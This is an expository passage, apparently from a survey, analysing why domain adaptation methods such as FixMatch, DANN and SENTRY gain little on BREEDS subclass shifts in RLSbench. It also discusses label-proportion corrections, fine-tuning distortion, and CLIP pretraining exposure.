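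Each BREEDS task has one source and four targets, which differ in their subclasses and in where their photographs come from. ImageNet-V2 is a later collection whose makers tried to repeat ImageNet's original procedure. The targets for the apes of Living-17 are as follows.

| | Photographs from ImageNet | Photographs from ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training subclasses | gibbons and orangutans | gibbons and orangutans |
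| New subclasses | gorillas and chimpanzees | gorillas and chimpanzees |

Only the lower left target matches the standard BREEDS test. The upper left target contains new photographs of familiar animals, so it has no subclass shift.

Garg and colleagues then varied the label proportions across five levels. They left the proportions unchanged at the first level and, at the other four, drew new target proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of shares that add up to one. A smaller Dirichlet parameter makes the shares more uneven. For example, if all 17 superclasses have a parameter of 1, each makes up 5.9% of the target on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, so some superclasses almost disappear while others become several times as common as before.

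The benchmark compares 13 domain adaptation methods. They include DANN and CDANN, versions of both that weight the source images by estimated target proportions, and four kinds of pseudo-labelling, among them FixMatch, Noisy Student and SENTRY. Garg and colleagues tuned each method by its accuracy on held-out source images, without using target labels.

### Batch-norm adaptation and TENT

RLSbench also tests methods that take a finished source-trained network and make small changes to it using unlabelled target images. Two of them work on the network's batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer takes a number $z$ computed from an image and rescales it:

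$$\hat z = g \cdot \frac{z - m}{s} + b.$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $z$ over many images, and $g$ and $b$ are learned. After standard training, $m$ and $s$ describe the source images. *Batch-norm adaptation* replaces them with values from the target. Garg and colleagues' code does this by running the target images through the network to update the layers' averages. All the learned weights stay the same.

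This can help when a change affects every image in a similar way. For example, if the target photographs are all darker, $z$ may be lower for all of them, and subtracting the new mean removes the difference. There is less reason to expect it to help on the two Living-17 targets whose photographs, like the source photographs, come from ImageNet.

It can also do harm when the label proportions change. Suppose that $z$ is 2 for every ape and 0 for every other animal. If apes make up 1/17 of the source, the mean is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so apes get a normalised value of 4.0. If half of the target images show apes, the mean and standard deviation both become 1, and the apes' value falls to 1.0. The later layers were trained with a value of 4.0 for apes, so 1.0 is much weaker evidence for "ape", even though the pictures of apes have not changed.

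*TENT* goes a step further and adjusts $g$ and $b$ to make the network's predictions on target images more confident. It minimises their entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is largest when all the superclasses are equally likely and zero when the network is certain. A prediction of 60% "monkey" and 40% "ape" has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. If the image shows a chimpanzee, TENT can therefore push the network further towards the wrong answer, much as pseudo-labelling can. It has fewer ways to do so, since it leaves most of the network alone. The code makes a single pass over the target images with a small learning rate of 0.0001.

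Such methods are known to be sensitive to label proportions. *BatchBench* (2026), a leaderboard for classifying microscope images of cells, combines new image sources with new label proportions, a setting in which it says many test-time adaptation methods degrade.

### Almost no gain on BREEDS

The table gives each method's accuracy in RLSbench, averaged over the four BREEDS tasks. Each task's score is itself an average over targets and levels of label-proportion shift.

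| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Difference from standard training |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 71.5 | +0.7 |
| Noisy Student | 71.3 | +0.5 |
| Standard training with augmentation | 70.8 | – |
| CDANN | 70.4 | −0.4 |
| DANN | 70.0 | −0.8 |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 69.4 | −1.4 |
| SENTRY | 57.6 | −13.2 |

All the methods except SENTRY are within about two points of each other. Neither form of feature alignment beats standard training, and the two best pseudo-labelling methods beat it only slightly.

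Augmentation matters much more than the choice among these methods. On Entity-30, standard training scored 62.6% without augmentation and 69.8% with it. This 7.2-point gain required no target images and was ten times FixMatch's average lead. Researchers who used strong augmentation for FixMatch but not for its baseline could easily attribute the gain from augmentation to pseudo-labelling.

### Correcting for label proportions

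Garg and colleagues tested two corrections that can be added to most of the methods. The first, *re-sampling*, draws the source images for each epoch so that every superclass is equally common, and the target images so that every *predicted* superclass is equally common. A method such as DANN then compares two sets with roughly matching superclass proportions.

The second, *re-weighting*, changes the finished classifier's predictions. If $\hat q(y)$ is the estimated share of superclass $y$ in the target, the corrected probability is

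$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, \frac{\hat q(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)},$$

where $p_{\text{train}}(y)$ is the superclass's share during training. If apes are twice as common in the target as in training, an image that could be either an ape or a monkey becomes more likely to get the label "ape".

The difficulty is estimating $\hat q$ without target labels. A common approach starts from the classifier's error rates on the source. Suppose that there are only apes and monkeys, and that the network labels 90% of source apes and 10% of source monkeys "ape". If it labels 40% of the target images "ape", the estimated share $\hat q$ solves

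$$0.9\,\hat q + 0.1\,(1 - \hat q) = 0.4,$$

which gives 37.5%. This is correct if the error rates are the same in the target. But suppose the network recognises only 60% of the new apes and mistakes 20% of the new monkeys for apes. A target that is half apes would then also produce 40% "ape" predictions, and the estimate would be 12.5 points too low. With balanced training data, the correction would turn a prediction of 55% "ape" into one of 42%, and the label would change to "monkey". Subclass shift changes exactly these error rates, so a correction designed for label proportions can add errors of its own.

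Across the whole benchmark, the two corrections often add 2 to 10 points of accuracy when the label proportions shift a lot, and change it by less than half a point when the proportions stay the same. The gains on BREEDS are smaller. FixMatch rises from 71.5% to 72.6% with both corrections, and standard training rises from 70.8% to 71.4% with re-weighting. FixMatch's lead over standard training therefore grows from 0.7 to 1.2 points, far below the 10.6 points in the STOC experiments.

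### How averaging shrinks the gain

The STOC experiments used one target per task, with new subclasses from the original ImageNet and no added change in label proportions. Each RLSbench average covers 20 conditions (four targets at five levels of change in label proportions), and only one of them corresponds to the STOC setup.

Two of the four targets contain only the training subclasses, where adaptation can improve accuracy only slightly. The network already has labels for all the source photographs, and ResNet-50 averaged about 90% when Santurkar and colleagues tested it on familiar subclasses. In the STOC experiments, standard training averaged 57.5% on new subclasses. RLSbench's 70.8% is close to the expected result for a mixture of familiar and new subclasses, with some further loss on ImageNet-V2.

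If FixMatch gained 10.6 points on both targets with new subclasses and nothing on the other two, its average gain would be 5.3 points. Including familiar subclasses in the average could therefore halve the gain, but could not by itself reduce it to 0.7 points. FixMatch would also have to lose about 9 points on familiar subclasses, which seems very unlikely when the label proportions are unchanged. When Garg and colleagues trained FixMatch on familiar subclasses with labels for a tenth of the photographs, it raised average accuracy from 73.1% to 81.0%. With all the labels there is less to gain, but a large loss would be surprising.

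The ImageNet-V2 targets may dilute the gain further because they are so small. Each version of ImageNet-V2 has ten photographs per class, or about 340 for the 34 new subclasses of Living-17, while the original ImageNet has about 44,000 training photographs for the same subclasses. FixMatch has to spread labels from one unlabelled photograph to another, and ten photographs of gorillas leave large gaps between them. If FixMatch gains nothing on the ImageNet-V2 targets, only one target in four contributes to the gain.

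The table shows how the gain from the STOC experiments would shrink under different assumptions. In each row, FixMatch gains 10.6 points in the named conditions and nothing elsewhere.

| Where FixMatch gains 10.6 points | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Both targets with new subclasses, at all five levels | 5.3 |
| The new subclasses from ImageNet only, at all five levels | 2.7 |
| Both targets with new subclasses, unchanged proportions only | 1.1 |
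| The new subclasses from ImageNet only, unchanged proportions only | 0.5 |
| *Measured in RLSbench* | *0.7* |

The measured gain lies between the last two cases, so RLSbench's averages are compatible with a large gain on the standard BREEDS test if most of that gain disappears when the label proportions change. The arithmetic does not prove that this happened, because FixMatch could also have gained only a point or two on the new subclasses in RLSbench, regardless of the label proportions.

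### Does a change in label proportions remove the rest?

Changing the class proportions is likely to do some harm. Suppose the network recognises 60% of the new apes and labels 10% of the new monkeys "ape". If each superclass makes up 1/17 of the target, only 14% of these "ape" labels are wrong. If monkeys make up 20% of the target and apes only 2%, the wrong labels cover 2.0% of the target and the correct ones 1.2%, so 63% of them are wrong. The network is no worse at telling apes from monkeys, but its pseudo-labels for apes are much less useful.

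The case against DANN is stronger, because the harm follows from its objective. As in the earlier example with two labels, perfectly aligned features force mistakes wherever the label proportions differ:

$$\epsilon_S + \epsilon_T \ge \frac12 \sum_{y} \big|p_S(y) - p_T(y)\big|.$$

With 17 equally common superclasses in the source, and target proportions drawn with a parameter of 1 for each, the right-hand side averages about 36%. A classifier with a source error of 8% would have a target error of at least 28%, even if it matched every gorilla with an orangutan. Real networks can do better because they don't align features perfectly. But the bound shows why the gains of about 5 to 8 points that Shen and colleagues found for DANN with matching augmentation might not hold in RLSbench.

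Garg and colleagues found widespread failures under label-proportion shift across their benchmark, so the shift's general effect is well established. It is less clear how much of FixMatch's missing gain the shift explains on BREEDS. If it were the only problem and the corrections solved it, corrected FixMatch should beat corrected standard training by 2.7 to 5.3 points, but the actual lead is 1.2 points. One possible reason is that the corrections work poorly on new subclasses, since they depend on predictions that are often wrong there. Another is that FixMatch gained less in RLSbench even before the proportions changed.

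A comparison on the new ImageNet subclasses, with label proportions unchanged, would distinguish these explanations. If averaging and label proportions account for the whole conflict, FixMatch should lead by about 10 points there. The averages in RLSbench's main tables don't show this comparison, but Garg and colleagues state that they released their logs and models, so it may not require new training.

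A later paper, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, at least separates BREEDS tests with the training subclasses from those with new ones. Both groups include ImageNet-V2 and artificially damaged photographs. The paper studies how to predict a model's accuracy, so it does not show which adaptation method is best, but the same division would make comparisons of methods much easier to interpret.

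### Explanations that do not fit

Differences between networks cannot explain why RLSbench and the STOC experiments conflict, because both trained ResNet-18 on BREEDS from random weights. Both also kept 20% of the photographs for evaluation.

They may matter when comparing RLSbench with other studies. Cai and colleagues found a 16-point gain for FixMatch, but they used a larger network that had already been pretrained with SwAV and trained on the source data, so its first pseudo-labels were much better than those of an untrained network. However, the STOC experiments showed a gain of more than 10 points without either advantage, so a large gain doesn't require a good starting network.

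Augmentation does not explain the conflict either. Standard training in the STOC experiments used the same strong distortions as the RLSbench baseline, and FixMatch still beat it easily. A weak baseline could inflate the gains in other studies, but the evidence is mixed. Shen and colleagues found that stronger augmentation barely changed the results of standard training on Entity-30, while RLSbench shows a gain of 7.2 points from augmentation on the same task. However, Shen and colleagues compared two kinds of augmentation, whereas RLSbench compares augmentation with none, and half of its targets contain familiar subclasses. These differences could explain the different results, but no experiment has tested them separately.

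In RLSbench, choosing when to stop training by accuracy on labelled target images instead of source images changes accuracy by about 2 points. A study that used target labels to decide when to stop could report scores about 2 points too high. The effect on its *gain* could be larger or smaller, depending on whether the baseline also benefited. The STOC experiments chose their settings by source accuracy, as RLSbench did, so the stopping rule cannot explain a 10-point gap between them.

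The remaining difference in the training procedure is which images FixMatch pseudo-labels. In the STOC experiments, according to the paper's appendix, its unlabelled data included both source and target photographs, whereas in RLSbench it pseudo-labels only the target photographs. The extra source images would have mostly correct pseudo-labels, and training on strongly altered views of them might help the network link gibbons and orangutans to gorillas. But the network already trains on strongly altered source images with their true labels, so the extra images seem unlikely to add many points. Neither paper tests the effect of including source images in the unlabelled data.

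### Why SENTRY does so badly

Dilution can shrink a gain but cannot turn it into a 13-point loss, so SENTRY's result needs a separate explanation. In Shen and colleagues' experiments with standard augmentation, SENTRY beat standard training on Living-17 by 15 points. In RLSbench, it averages 57.6% over all four targets, which is about what standard training scores on the new subclasses alone. SENTRY must therefore have done poorly on at least some of the targets with familiar subclasses too. This suggests that the networks never learned the source task properly, rather than learning it and then adapting badly.

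The most likely cause is that RLSbench trains SENTRY from random weights on BREEDS, while Shen and colleagues started from a classifier that had already had 500 epochs of standard training. SENTRY makes a prediction more confident when altered views of an image get the same label. With a trained classifier, such agreement is some evidence that the label is right, but an untrained network can give all the views the same label because it gives almost every image that label.

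Two findings support this explanation. Garg and colleagues report that SENTRY was unstable without pretrained weights. SENTRY also lost almost all of its advantage on Living-17 when Shen and colleagues shortened the initial phase of standard training. This shows that SENTRY depends on its starting point, but because they did not remove the phase entirely, it does not show that SENTRY would lose another 13 points if it started from scratch.

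The code suggests two further causes, both conjectural. The first is that SENTRY trains its feature extractor at a tenth of the learning rate of its final layer, whatever the starting weights. This suits a pretrained network, whose features need only small changes, but a network with random weights has to learn all its features and could end up undertrained at the lower rate.

The second is a term in SENTRY's loss that spreads predictions across the superclasses. If $p_k$ is the probability of superclass $k$ for a target image and $\bar p_k$ is the average probability over recent target images, the term is proportional to

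$$\sum_k p_k \log \bar p_k.$$

Minimising this term moves probability towards superclasses that the network has rarely predicted. For instance, if "ape" has averaged 20% and "crab" 2%, the logarithms are −1.6 and −3.9, so the loss falls when the network moves probability from "ape" to "crab". This helps stop the network from giving every image the same label, and it suits the standard Living-17 target, where the superclasses are equally common. In RLSbench, a fifth of the target images may really show apes, and the term would then push some correct predictions towards "crab".

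Running RLSbench's version of SENTRY from a source-trained classifier would test the first explanation, and raising the feature extractor's learning rate in a run from random weights would test the second. If the term that spreads predictions causes SENTRY's deficit, the deficit should be much smaller when the label proportions are unchanged.

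## Pretrained models that may already have seen the target subclasses

RLSbench trains its BREEDS networks from random weights. This seems to hurt SENTRY, but it means the starting network has not been trained on photographs of gorillas. In practice, people usually start from a network pretrained on a large image collection, and ImageNet is one of the most common choices. The BREEDS tasks consist of ImageNet classes, so a network pretrained on ImageNet's labels has already learned to label gorillas and chimpanzees. A network pretrained on images and captions from the web was almost certainly trained on pictures of them too.

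The same target score therefore means different things, depending on what the network's training included.

| Target subclasses in training | Example | What a high target score shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | standard training on source photographs | the network extends superclasses to subclasses it has never seen |
| Unlabelled photographs | SwAV on source and target photographs | source labels carry over to subclasses the network has seen but has no labels for |
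| Photographs with captions | CLIP, described below | the same, or the captions supplied the answer |
| Photographs with subclass labels | an ordinary ImageNet classifier | the network can use what it learned from those labels |

A classifier trained on all thousand ImageNet labels doesn't need to adapt to Living-17, because a lookup table can convert a label such as "gorilla" to "ape". Replacing its last layer and training the new one on gibbons and orangutans doesn't undo the earlier training on gorillas, because the remaining layers have already learned from labels to separate gorillas from bears.

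Classifiers trained on ImageNet labels are still suitable for other research. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) studies methods that return a set of possible labels and control how often the set includes the right one. It groups ImageNet classes using the BREEDS approach, varies how common each group is, and tests three of these classifiers. This is a fair test of those methods, but since the classifiers were already trained on the classes, it does not test unseen subclasses.

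### Pretraining on more of ImageNet

SwAV's accuracy rose when Shen and colleagues pretrained it on a larger unlabelled collection. They also tried published networks from two related methods, DINO and Barlow Twins, and trained every classifier on source labels only.

| Pretraining method | Unlabelled photographs | Living-17 target (%) | Entity-30 target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | source and target | 75.1 | 62.0 |
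| SwAV | larger collection | 82.0 | 65.9 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 83.1 | 64.5 |
| Barlow Twins | ImageNet | 85.1 | 64.5 |

Shen and colleagues describe the larger collection only as a superset of the source and target, but it was probably all of ImageNet. If so, it added no new photographs of gorillas or chimpanzees, because the smaller collection already included the target training photographs. The extra 6.9 points on Living-17 would then come from other classes, including other apes such as siamangs, and from the greater variety of images.

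The dataset sizes fit this explanation. Living-17 uses 68 ImageNet classes and Entity-30 uses 240, so all of ImageNet is about 15 times as large as Living-17 and four times as large as Entity-30. SwAV gained more on Living-17, where the increase in data was larger. DINO and Barlow Twins scored higher than SwAV on Living-17, possibly because they trained for 800 and 1,000 epochs rather than 400, but they scored slightly lower on Entity-30.

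### How fine-tuning can damage good features

A pretrained network still needs a superclass classifier, which can be trained on source labels in two ways. *Linear probing* keeps the features fixed and fits only the last layer. (Last-layer retraining, as used earlier, does the same with target labels.) *Full fine-tuning* trains every layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared the two on ten distribution shifts in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. On average, full fine-tuning had about 2 points higher source accuracy than linear probing and about 7 points lower target accuracy.

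As a small example of how this can happen, suppose pretraining produced one feature, $z = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ measures a visual cue found in orangutans and $x_2$ measures one found in gorillas. Both weights start at 1, so the feature responds equally to the two animals. The last layer multiplies $z$ by a number $v$ to get a score for "ape", and the correct score for any ape is 1. The labelled source image is an orangutan with $x = (1, 0)$, and the target image is a gorilla with $x = (0, 1)$.

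Linear probing sets $v = 1$, which gives both animals the correct score. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and the feature weights together. If $v$ starts at 0, training raises both $v$ and $b_1$ until the orangutan's score is 1. It never changes $b_2$, because the gorilla cue is absent from the source image. When the training steps are very small, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends where

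$$v\,b_1 = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_1^2 - v^2 = 1.$$

The solution is $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$. The orangutan's score is now correct, but the gorilla's is only 0.79. The feature no longer responds equally to the two apes, and the last layer has adjusted to its response to the orangutan. Stopping early would not help, because the gorilla's score rises throughout training.

Starting with linear probing prevents the damage. It sets $v$ to 1, which gives the orangutan the correct score, so fine-tuning has no error to correct and doesn't change the feature. With imperfect features, some error remains that fine-tuning can reduce, but it usually has less to change. Kumar and colleagues call this two-step method LP-FT.

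Kumar and colleagues prove a more general result for two-layer linear networks that predict a number. If the pretrained features are perfect, then under mild conditions linear probing has no target error, while full fine-tuning from a random last layer has some target error at every point in training. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning fits the source better because it can correct them. The comparison assumes that one set of features suits both source and target. Kumar and colleagues suggest that pretraining can produce such features when its data cover both, so the theory mainly concerns networks pretrained on images like the target's.

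### Fine-tuning on Living-17 and Entity-30

For their main BREEDS experiments, Kumar and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method. They also tested two image networks from CLIP, a model trained on web images and their captions: a ResNet-50 and the larger ViT-B/16. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Pretrained network | Task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
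|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | Living-17 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 82.6 |
| MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | Entity-30 | 63.2 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Living-17 | 78.6 | 67.3 | 77.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Living-17 | 87.6 | 81.5 | 86.1 |

Full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing in every row, by 2.5 to 11.3 points. LP-FT recovered most of the loss and had the highest source accuracy in all four cases. With MoCo-v2, its differences from linear probing are within the margin of error.

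The problem is hard to detect from source accuracy. With the CLIP ResNet-50, linear probing and full fine-tuning both scored 94.7% on the source, but their target scores differed by 11.3 points. With MoCo-v2 on Living-17, full fine-tuning had slightly higher source accuracy than linear probing (97.1% compared with 96.5%) but did worse on the new subclasses.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved on Living-17. Full fine-tuning moved them by an average distance of 0.0188 for source images and 0.0167 for target images. The theory predicts that the features of the new target subclasses move less, but they moved only 11% less. The real networks therefore differ from the small example, in which the gorilla's feature does not move at all. LP-FT moved both sets of features by about 0.001, which is better evidence that the starting last layer controls how much the features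 change.

Other ways of protecting the pretrained features also helped. A learning rate ten times higher for the last layer than for the rest of the network raised target accuracy to 80.4%, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights raised it to 80.0%. Shen and colleagues used a tenfold difference in learning rates when they fine-tuned SwAV on Living-17, so their scores may already include some of this benefit.

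Linear probing does not always beat full fine-tuning. With an older MoCo-v1 network, whose features were worse, it scored 66% on the Living-17 target, compared with 71% for full fine-tuning. Its score also depends on how strongly training penalises large weights in the last layer. Using target labels to choose the penalty strength raised linear probing's score on Entity-30 from 63.2% to about 69%, but raised full fine-tuning's only to about 64%. An unsupervised learner has no target labels with which to make this choice, but the gain suggests that the features contained useful information that the source-fitted classifier missed.

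These scores are far above the 58.2% that Santurkar and colleagues got by training a ResNet-50 from scratch, but the gap may not be only because MoCo-v2 is better at generalizing "ape" from gibbons and orangutans to other apes. MoCo-v2 had also trained on over a thousand unlabelled photographs of most target subclasses, and on hundreds of other kinds of object.

### What captions add

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained on 400 million image–caption pairs. Training moves an image's features closer to those of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

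Captions can provide information that unlabelled photographs cannot. In the earlier thought experiment, no algorithm could tell a world in which gorillas were apes from one in which they were bears. A caption such as "a gorilla, the largest living ape" distinguishes the two. A high CLIP score therefore does not contradict the impossibility argument, because CLIP may have had information about the target labels.

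CLIP can also classify images without any source labels. The user writes a short text for each superclass, such as "a photo of an ape", and CLIP picks the text whose features are closest to those of the image. The division into source and target subclasses then loses its meaning, since the classifier is given no labelled examples of either gibbons or gorillas.

### Giving CLIP the names of the subclasses

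People are more likely to caption a picture of a gorilla "gorilla" than "ape", so CLIP may recognise the subclass more easily than the superclass. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLS*, used this to improve its predictions. Their method gives CLIP a list of subclass names for each superclass and calculates probabilities for the subclasses and superclasses separately. It multiplies each subclass's probability by that of its superclass, picks the subclass with the highest product, and returns the superclass it belongs to:

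$$\hat s = \arg\max_s \; p_{\text{sub}}(s \mid x)\; p_{\text{super}}(c(s) \mid x), \qquad \hat y = c(\hat s),$$

where $c(s)$ is the superclass of $s$. For example, suppose CLIP gives a gorilla photograph a probability of 0.5 for "monkey" and 0.4 for "ape". Among the subclasses, it gives 0.8 to "gorilla" and at most 0.05 to any kind of monkey. The product is 0.32 for "gorilla" and at most 0.025 for a monkey, so CHiLS correctly answers "ape".

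Novack and colleagues tested a large CLIP model on all four BREEDS tasks, using three lists of subclasses: the exact list for each task, a longer list of every ImageNet class beneath each superclass, and a list of ten possible subclasses per superclass generated by the language model GPT-3. Scores are percentages.

| Names given to CLIP | Living-17 | Non-living-26 | Entity-13 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
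| Superclasses only | 91.1 | 79.8 | 77.5 | 70.3 |
| With GPT-3's guesses | 91.6 | 81.7 | 78.1 | 71.7 |
| With all ImageNet subclasses | 93.2 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 86.7 |
| With the task's exact subclasses | 93.8 | 90.7 | 92.6 | 88.9 |

These are averages over several versions of each task, so they are not directly comparable with the target scores given earlier. Novack and colleagues also chose the wording of the text based on its accuracy with superclass names, and measuring that accuracy requires labelled images.

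The exact names added only 2.7 points on Living-17 but 18.6 on Entity-30, probably because "ape" and "bear" are everyday words, whereas people rarely caption a photo of a dog "carnivore". In a separate test on the ImageNet hierarchy, subclass names helped most when the categories were broad. At the top level, raw CLIP scored 67.4% and CHiLS scored 97.1%. At the sixth level, where most categories were already individual ImageNet classes, the gain was only 2.1 points.

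The exact lists also include oddly placed subclasses, such as knee pads under "footwear", that GPT-3 would probably not have suggested. But these are too rare to account for a gain of 18.6 points.

GPT-3's guesses helped much less than the real lists. Extra names did little harm, since expanding the exact list to every ImageNet class beneath each superclass lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points. CHiLS is therefore useful when someone knows roughly which subclasses may appear, but it avoids the problem that BREEDS was built to study, because the user lists gorillas as apes and the model does not have to infer this from gibbons and orangutans. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) extends the approach to several levels of a hierarchy.

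### Recent models and controlled pretraining

No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to report target accuracy on BREEDS for a current large vision or vision-language model. The only newly measured accuracies from those years appear to be in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, whose models were trained from scratch on source photographs. *ICED* (2026) instead uses BREEDS to make CLIP forget one subclass in each of 17 superclasses while retaining the other three. The paper describes the BREEDS photographs as closer to CLIP's pretraining data than those in CIFAR-10, its other test.

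Results on other datasets do not fill the gap. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 89.8% accuracy on iNaturalist 2021, a large collection of plant and animal photographs, for a classifier fitted on the model's features. That classifier was trained on labelled examples of the same species it was tested on, so the score measures how well the features separate similar species, not how well a classifier assigns unseen species to the right superclass.

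Controlling the pretraining data gives better evidence, but the existing studies mostly remove styles. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed renditions, such as drawings, from CLIP's training data. On its relative measure of accuracy, the resulting models scored around 1.0 or higher on natural images but only about 0.4 on most sets of renditions. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP on different mixtures of styles and left out some classes in the test style. Training on a wider range of styles improved accuracy on the missing combinations of class and style. However, the missing classes still appeared in other styles, so the test resembles recognising a drawing of a gorilla after learning about gorillas from photographs.

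*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) comes closer to a test of missing subclasses. It trained CLIP from scratch on 15 million captioned images and counted how often the captions mentioned each ImageNet class. CLIP's accuracy averaged 48% on the 29 classes with fewer than ten mentions, but ranged from 0% to 82% among the six with a single mention. CLIP also recognised 48% of kuvaszes and 20% of Dandie Dinmont terriers, two dog breeds that the captions never mentioned.

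Random guessing among a thousand classes would give 0.1% accuracy, and BREEDS would require only the answer "dog". But the paper warns that its count may have missed some captions. Counting names also does not show how many photographs of a breed were in the data, since someone may have captioned a kuvasz "our dog in the snow", which gives the superclass but not the subclass. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) finds that CLIP models generally do better on concepts that are more common in their pretraining data. Exposure therefore matters, but this finding does not show how the models perform on concepts they have never seen.

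A direct test would leave the target subclasses out of pretraining. This is difficult with web data, because removing images whose captions mention gorillas would miss gorilla photographs whose captions don't. It may be easier with collections gathered one concept at a time, such as those in *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025), which include a version limited to living organisms.

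The target subclasses would be even easier to remove from ImageNet, because its photographs are already sorted by class. An experimenter could pretrain SwAV on the 966 classes that are not Living-17 target subclasses, then fit the classifier on source labels as before. If target accuracy stayed near 82%, pretraining on a broad range of photographs would be enough to recognise new subclasses, such as gorillas, that were left out of it. If accuracy fell towards the 62.7% that SwAV reached with source photographs alone, most of the gain would depend on including the new subclasses in pretraining.

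## New subclasses compared with new styles

Pretraining also complicates comparisons between datasets. For RLSbench, Garg and colleagues trained their BREEDS networks from random weights, but they started from ImageNet-pretrained networks on three benchmarks where the style of the images changes and the kinds of object stay the same. *VisDA* goes from computer-generated images to real photographs, *Office-Home* from product pictures to art, clip art and everyday photographs, and *DomainNet* from photographs to paintings, sketches and clip art.

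Domain adaptation looks much more successful on these benchmarks than on BREEDS. That could mean new styles are easier to adapt to than new subclasses, but the other studies only partly support this.

### Gains within each study

The datasets differ in difficulty and number of categories, so their raw accuracies are not comparable. The table therefore gives each method's gain over standard training in the same study, in percentage points. For Shen and colleagues, both the method and standard training use strong augmentation.

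| Study | Method | New styles | New subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, RLSbench | DANN | VisDA +16.3, Office-Home +6.6, DomainNet +1.4 | BREEDS −0.8 |
| Garg and colleagues, RLSbench | FixMatch | VisDA +18.6, Office-Home +6.0, DomainNet +7.5 | BREEDS +0.7 |
| Shen and colleagues | DANN | DomainNet +8.1 | Living-17 +8.0, Entity-30 +5.0 |
| Shen and colleagues | SwAV | DomainNet +7.2 | Living-17 +11.8, Entity-30 +9.5 |
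| Garg and colleagues, STOC | FixMatch | VisDA +17.1, Office-Home +1.0 | BREEDS +10.6 |
| Garg and colleagues, STOC | SwAV | VisDA +42.6, Office-Home +13.1 | BREEDS +11.0 |

In RLSbench, both methods gained more on every style benchmark than on BREEDS. DANN lost slightly on average across the BREEDS tasks, gaining 2.8 points on Living-17 but losing about 2 points on each of the others.

The pattern does not hold in the experiments of Shen and colleagues, who trained every network from scratch. DANN gained as much on Living-17 as on DomainNet, and SwAV gained more on both BREEDS tasks than on DomainNet. Label proportions may have limited DANN's gain on DomainNet, because the proportions of the categories differ between styles there, while the superclasses in Living-17 are equally common.

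DANN's gain also varied widely between style shifts. The DomainNet figure is an average over 12 combinations of source and target style, and the gain ranged from 2.4 points (paintings to clip art) to 11.9 (photographs to sketches). DANN's gains on Living-17 and Entity-30 both fall within that range.

SENTRY's results varied even more. With its usual augmentation, it beat standard training on seven of the 12 combinations and fell far below it on the other five, sometimes to the level of random guessing. Standard training scored between 12% and 23% on those five, and between 21% and 46% on the seven where SENTRY helped. Starting accuracy therefore seems to matter at least as much as the type of shift for pseudo-labelling. On Living-17 and Entity-30, standard training already scores above 50%.

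The largest gain in the table is SwAV's on VisDA, where accuracy rose from 20.9% to 63.5%. The network with standard training had learned only from computer-generated images. SwAV's pretraining included the real photographs without their labels, so part of the gain probably came from learning what photographs look like in general. That part of the gain is not possible on BREEDS, because its source images are already photographs. On Office-Home, SwAV's gain was close to its gain on BREEDS.

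The contrast within RLSbench has other possible causes. One is that each benchmark includes some targets where adaptation has little to improve. Half of the BREEDS targets contain only the training subclasses, while a third of the VisDA targets and a quarter of the Office-Home and DomainNet targets are in the training style. This dilutes gains more on BREEDS than on the other benchmarks, although it cannot produce a loss.

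The starting weights may matter more. SENTRY gained 18.8 points on VisDA, where it started from an ImageNet-pretrained network, and lost 13.2 on BREEDS, where it started from random weights. ImageNet pretraining teaches a network to recognise many objects in real photographs, and the VisDA targets are real photographs, so DANN may only have to connect the computer-generated images to features the network already has.

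Pretraining cannot explain every difference. Garg and colleagues also trained from random weights on *Camelyon17*, where the network has to recognise tumours in tissue slides from new hospitals. DANN gained 9.7 points on that dataset but lost 8.9 on the satellite images of FMoW, even though it started from an ImageNet-pretrained network on FMoW.

### A change shared by every category

One possible explanation is that a new style changes every category in much the same way, whereas a new subclass changes each category differently. A sketch has less colour and texture than a photograph, whether it shows a clock or a butterfly. In Living-17, the target apes are darker than the source orangutans, but the target polar bears are lighter than the source bears, so no single correction would suit both categories.

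Let $\mu_k$ be the average features of category $k$ in the source, and $\mu_k + s_k$ its average features in the target. If every category has the same shift $s_k = s$, and the categories are equally common, the overall averages of source and target differ by exactly $s$. Subtracting this difference from the target features removes the shift from every category's average without using labels.

For new subclasses, suppose that the changes $s_k$ are independent, average zero and have a mean squared length of $\sigma^2$. With $K$ categories, subtracting the overall difference $\bar s = \frac1K \sum_k s_k$ leaves

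$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s_k - \bar s\|^2 = \Big(1 - \frac1K\Big)\sigma^2.$$

With 17 superclasses, this removes about 6% of the squared change. These assumptions suit BREEDS fairly well, because the program chooses at random which half of each superclass becomes the source. If it had put gorillas and chimpanzees in the source instead, the change for apes would have pointed in the opposite direction.

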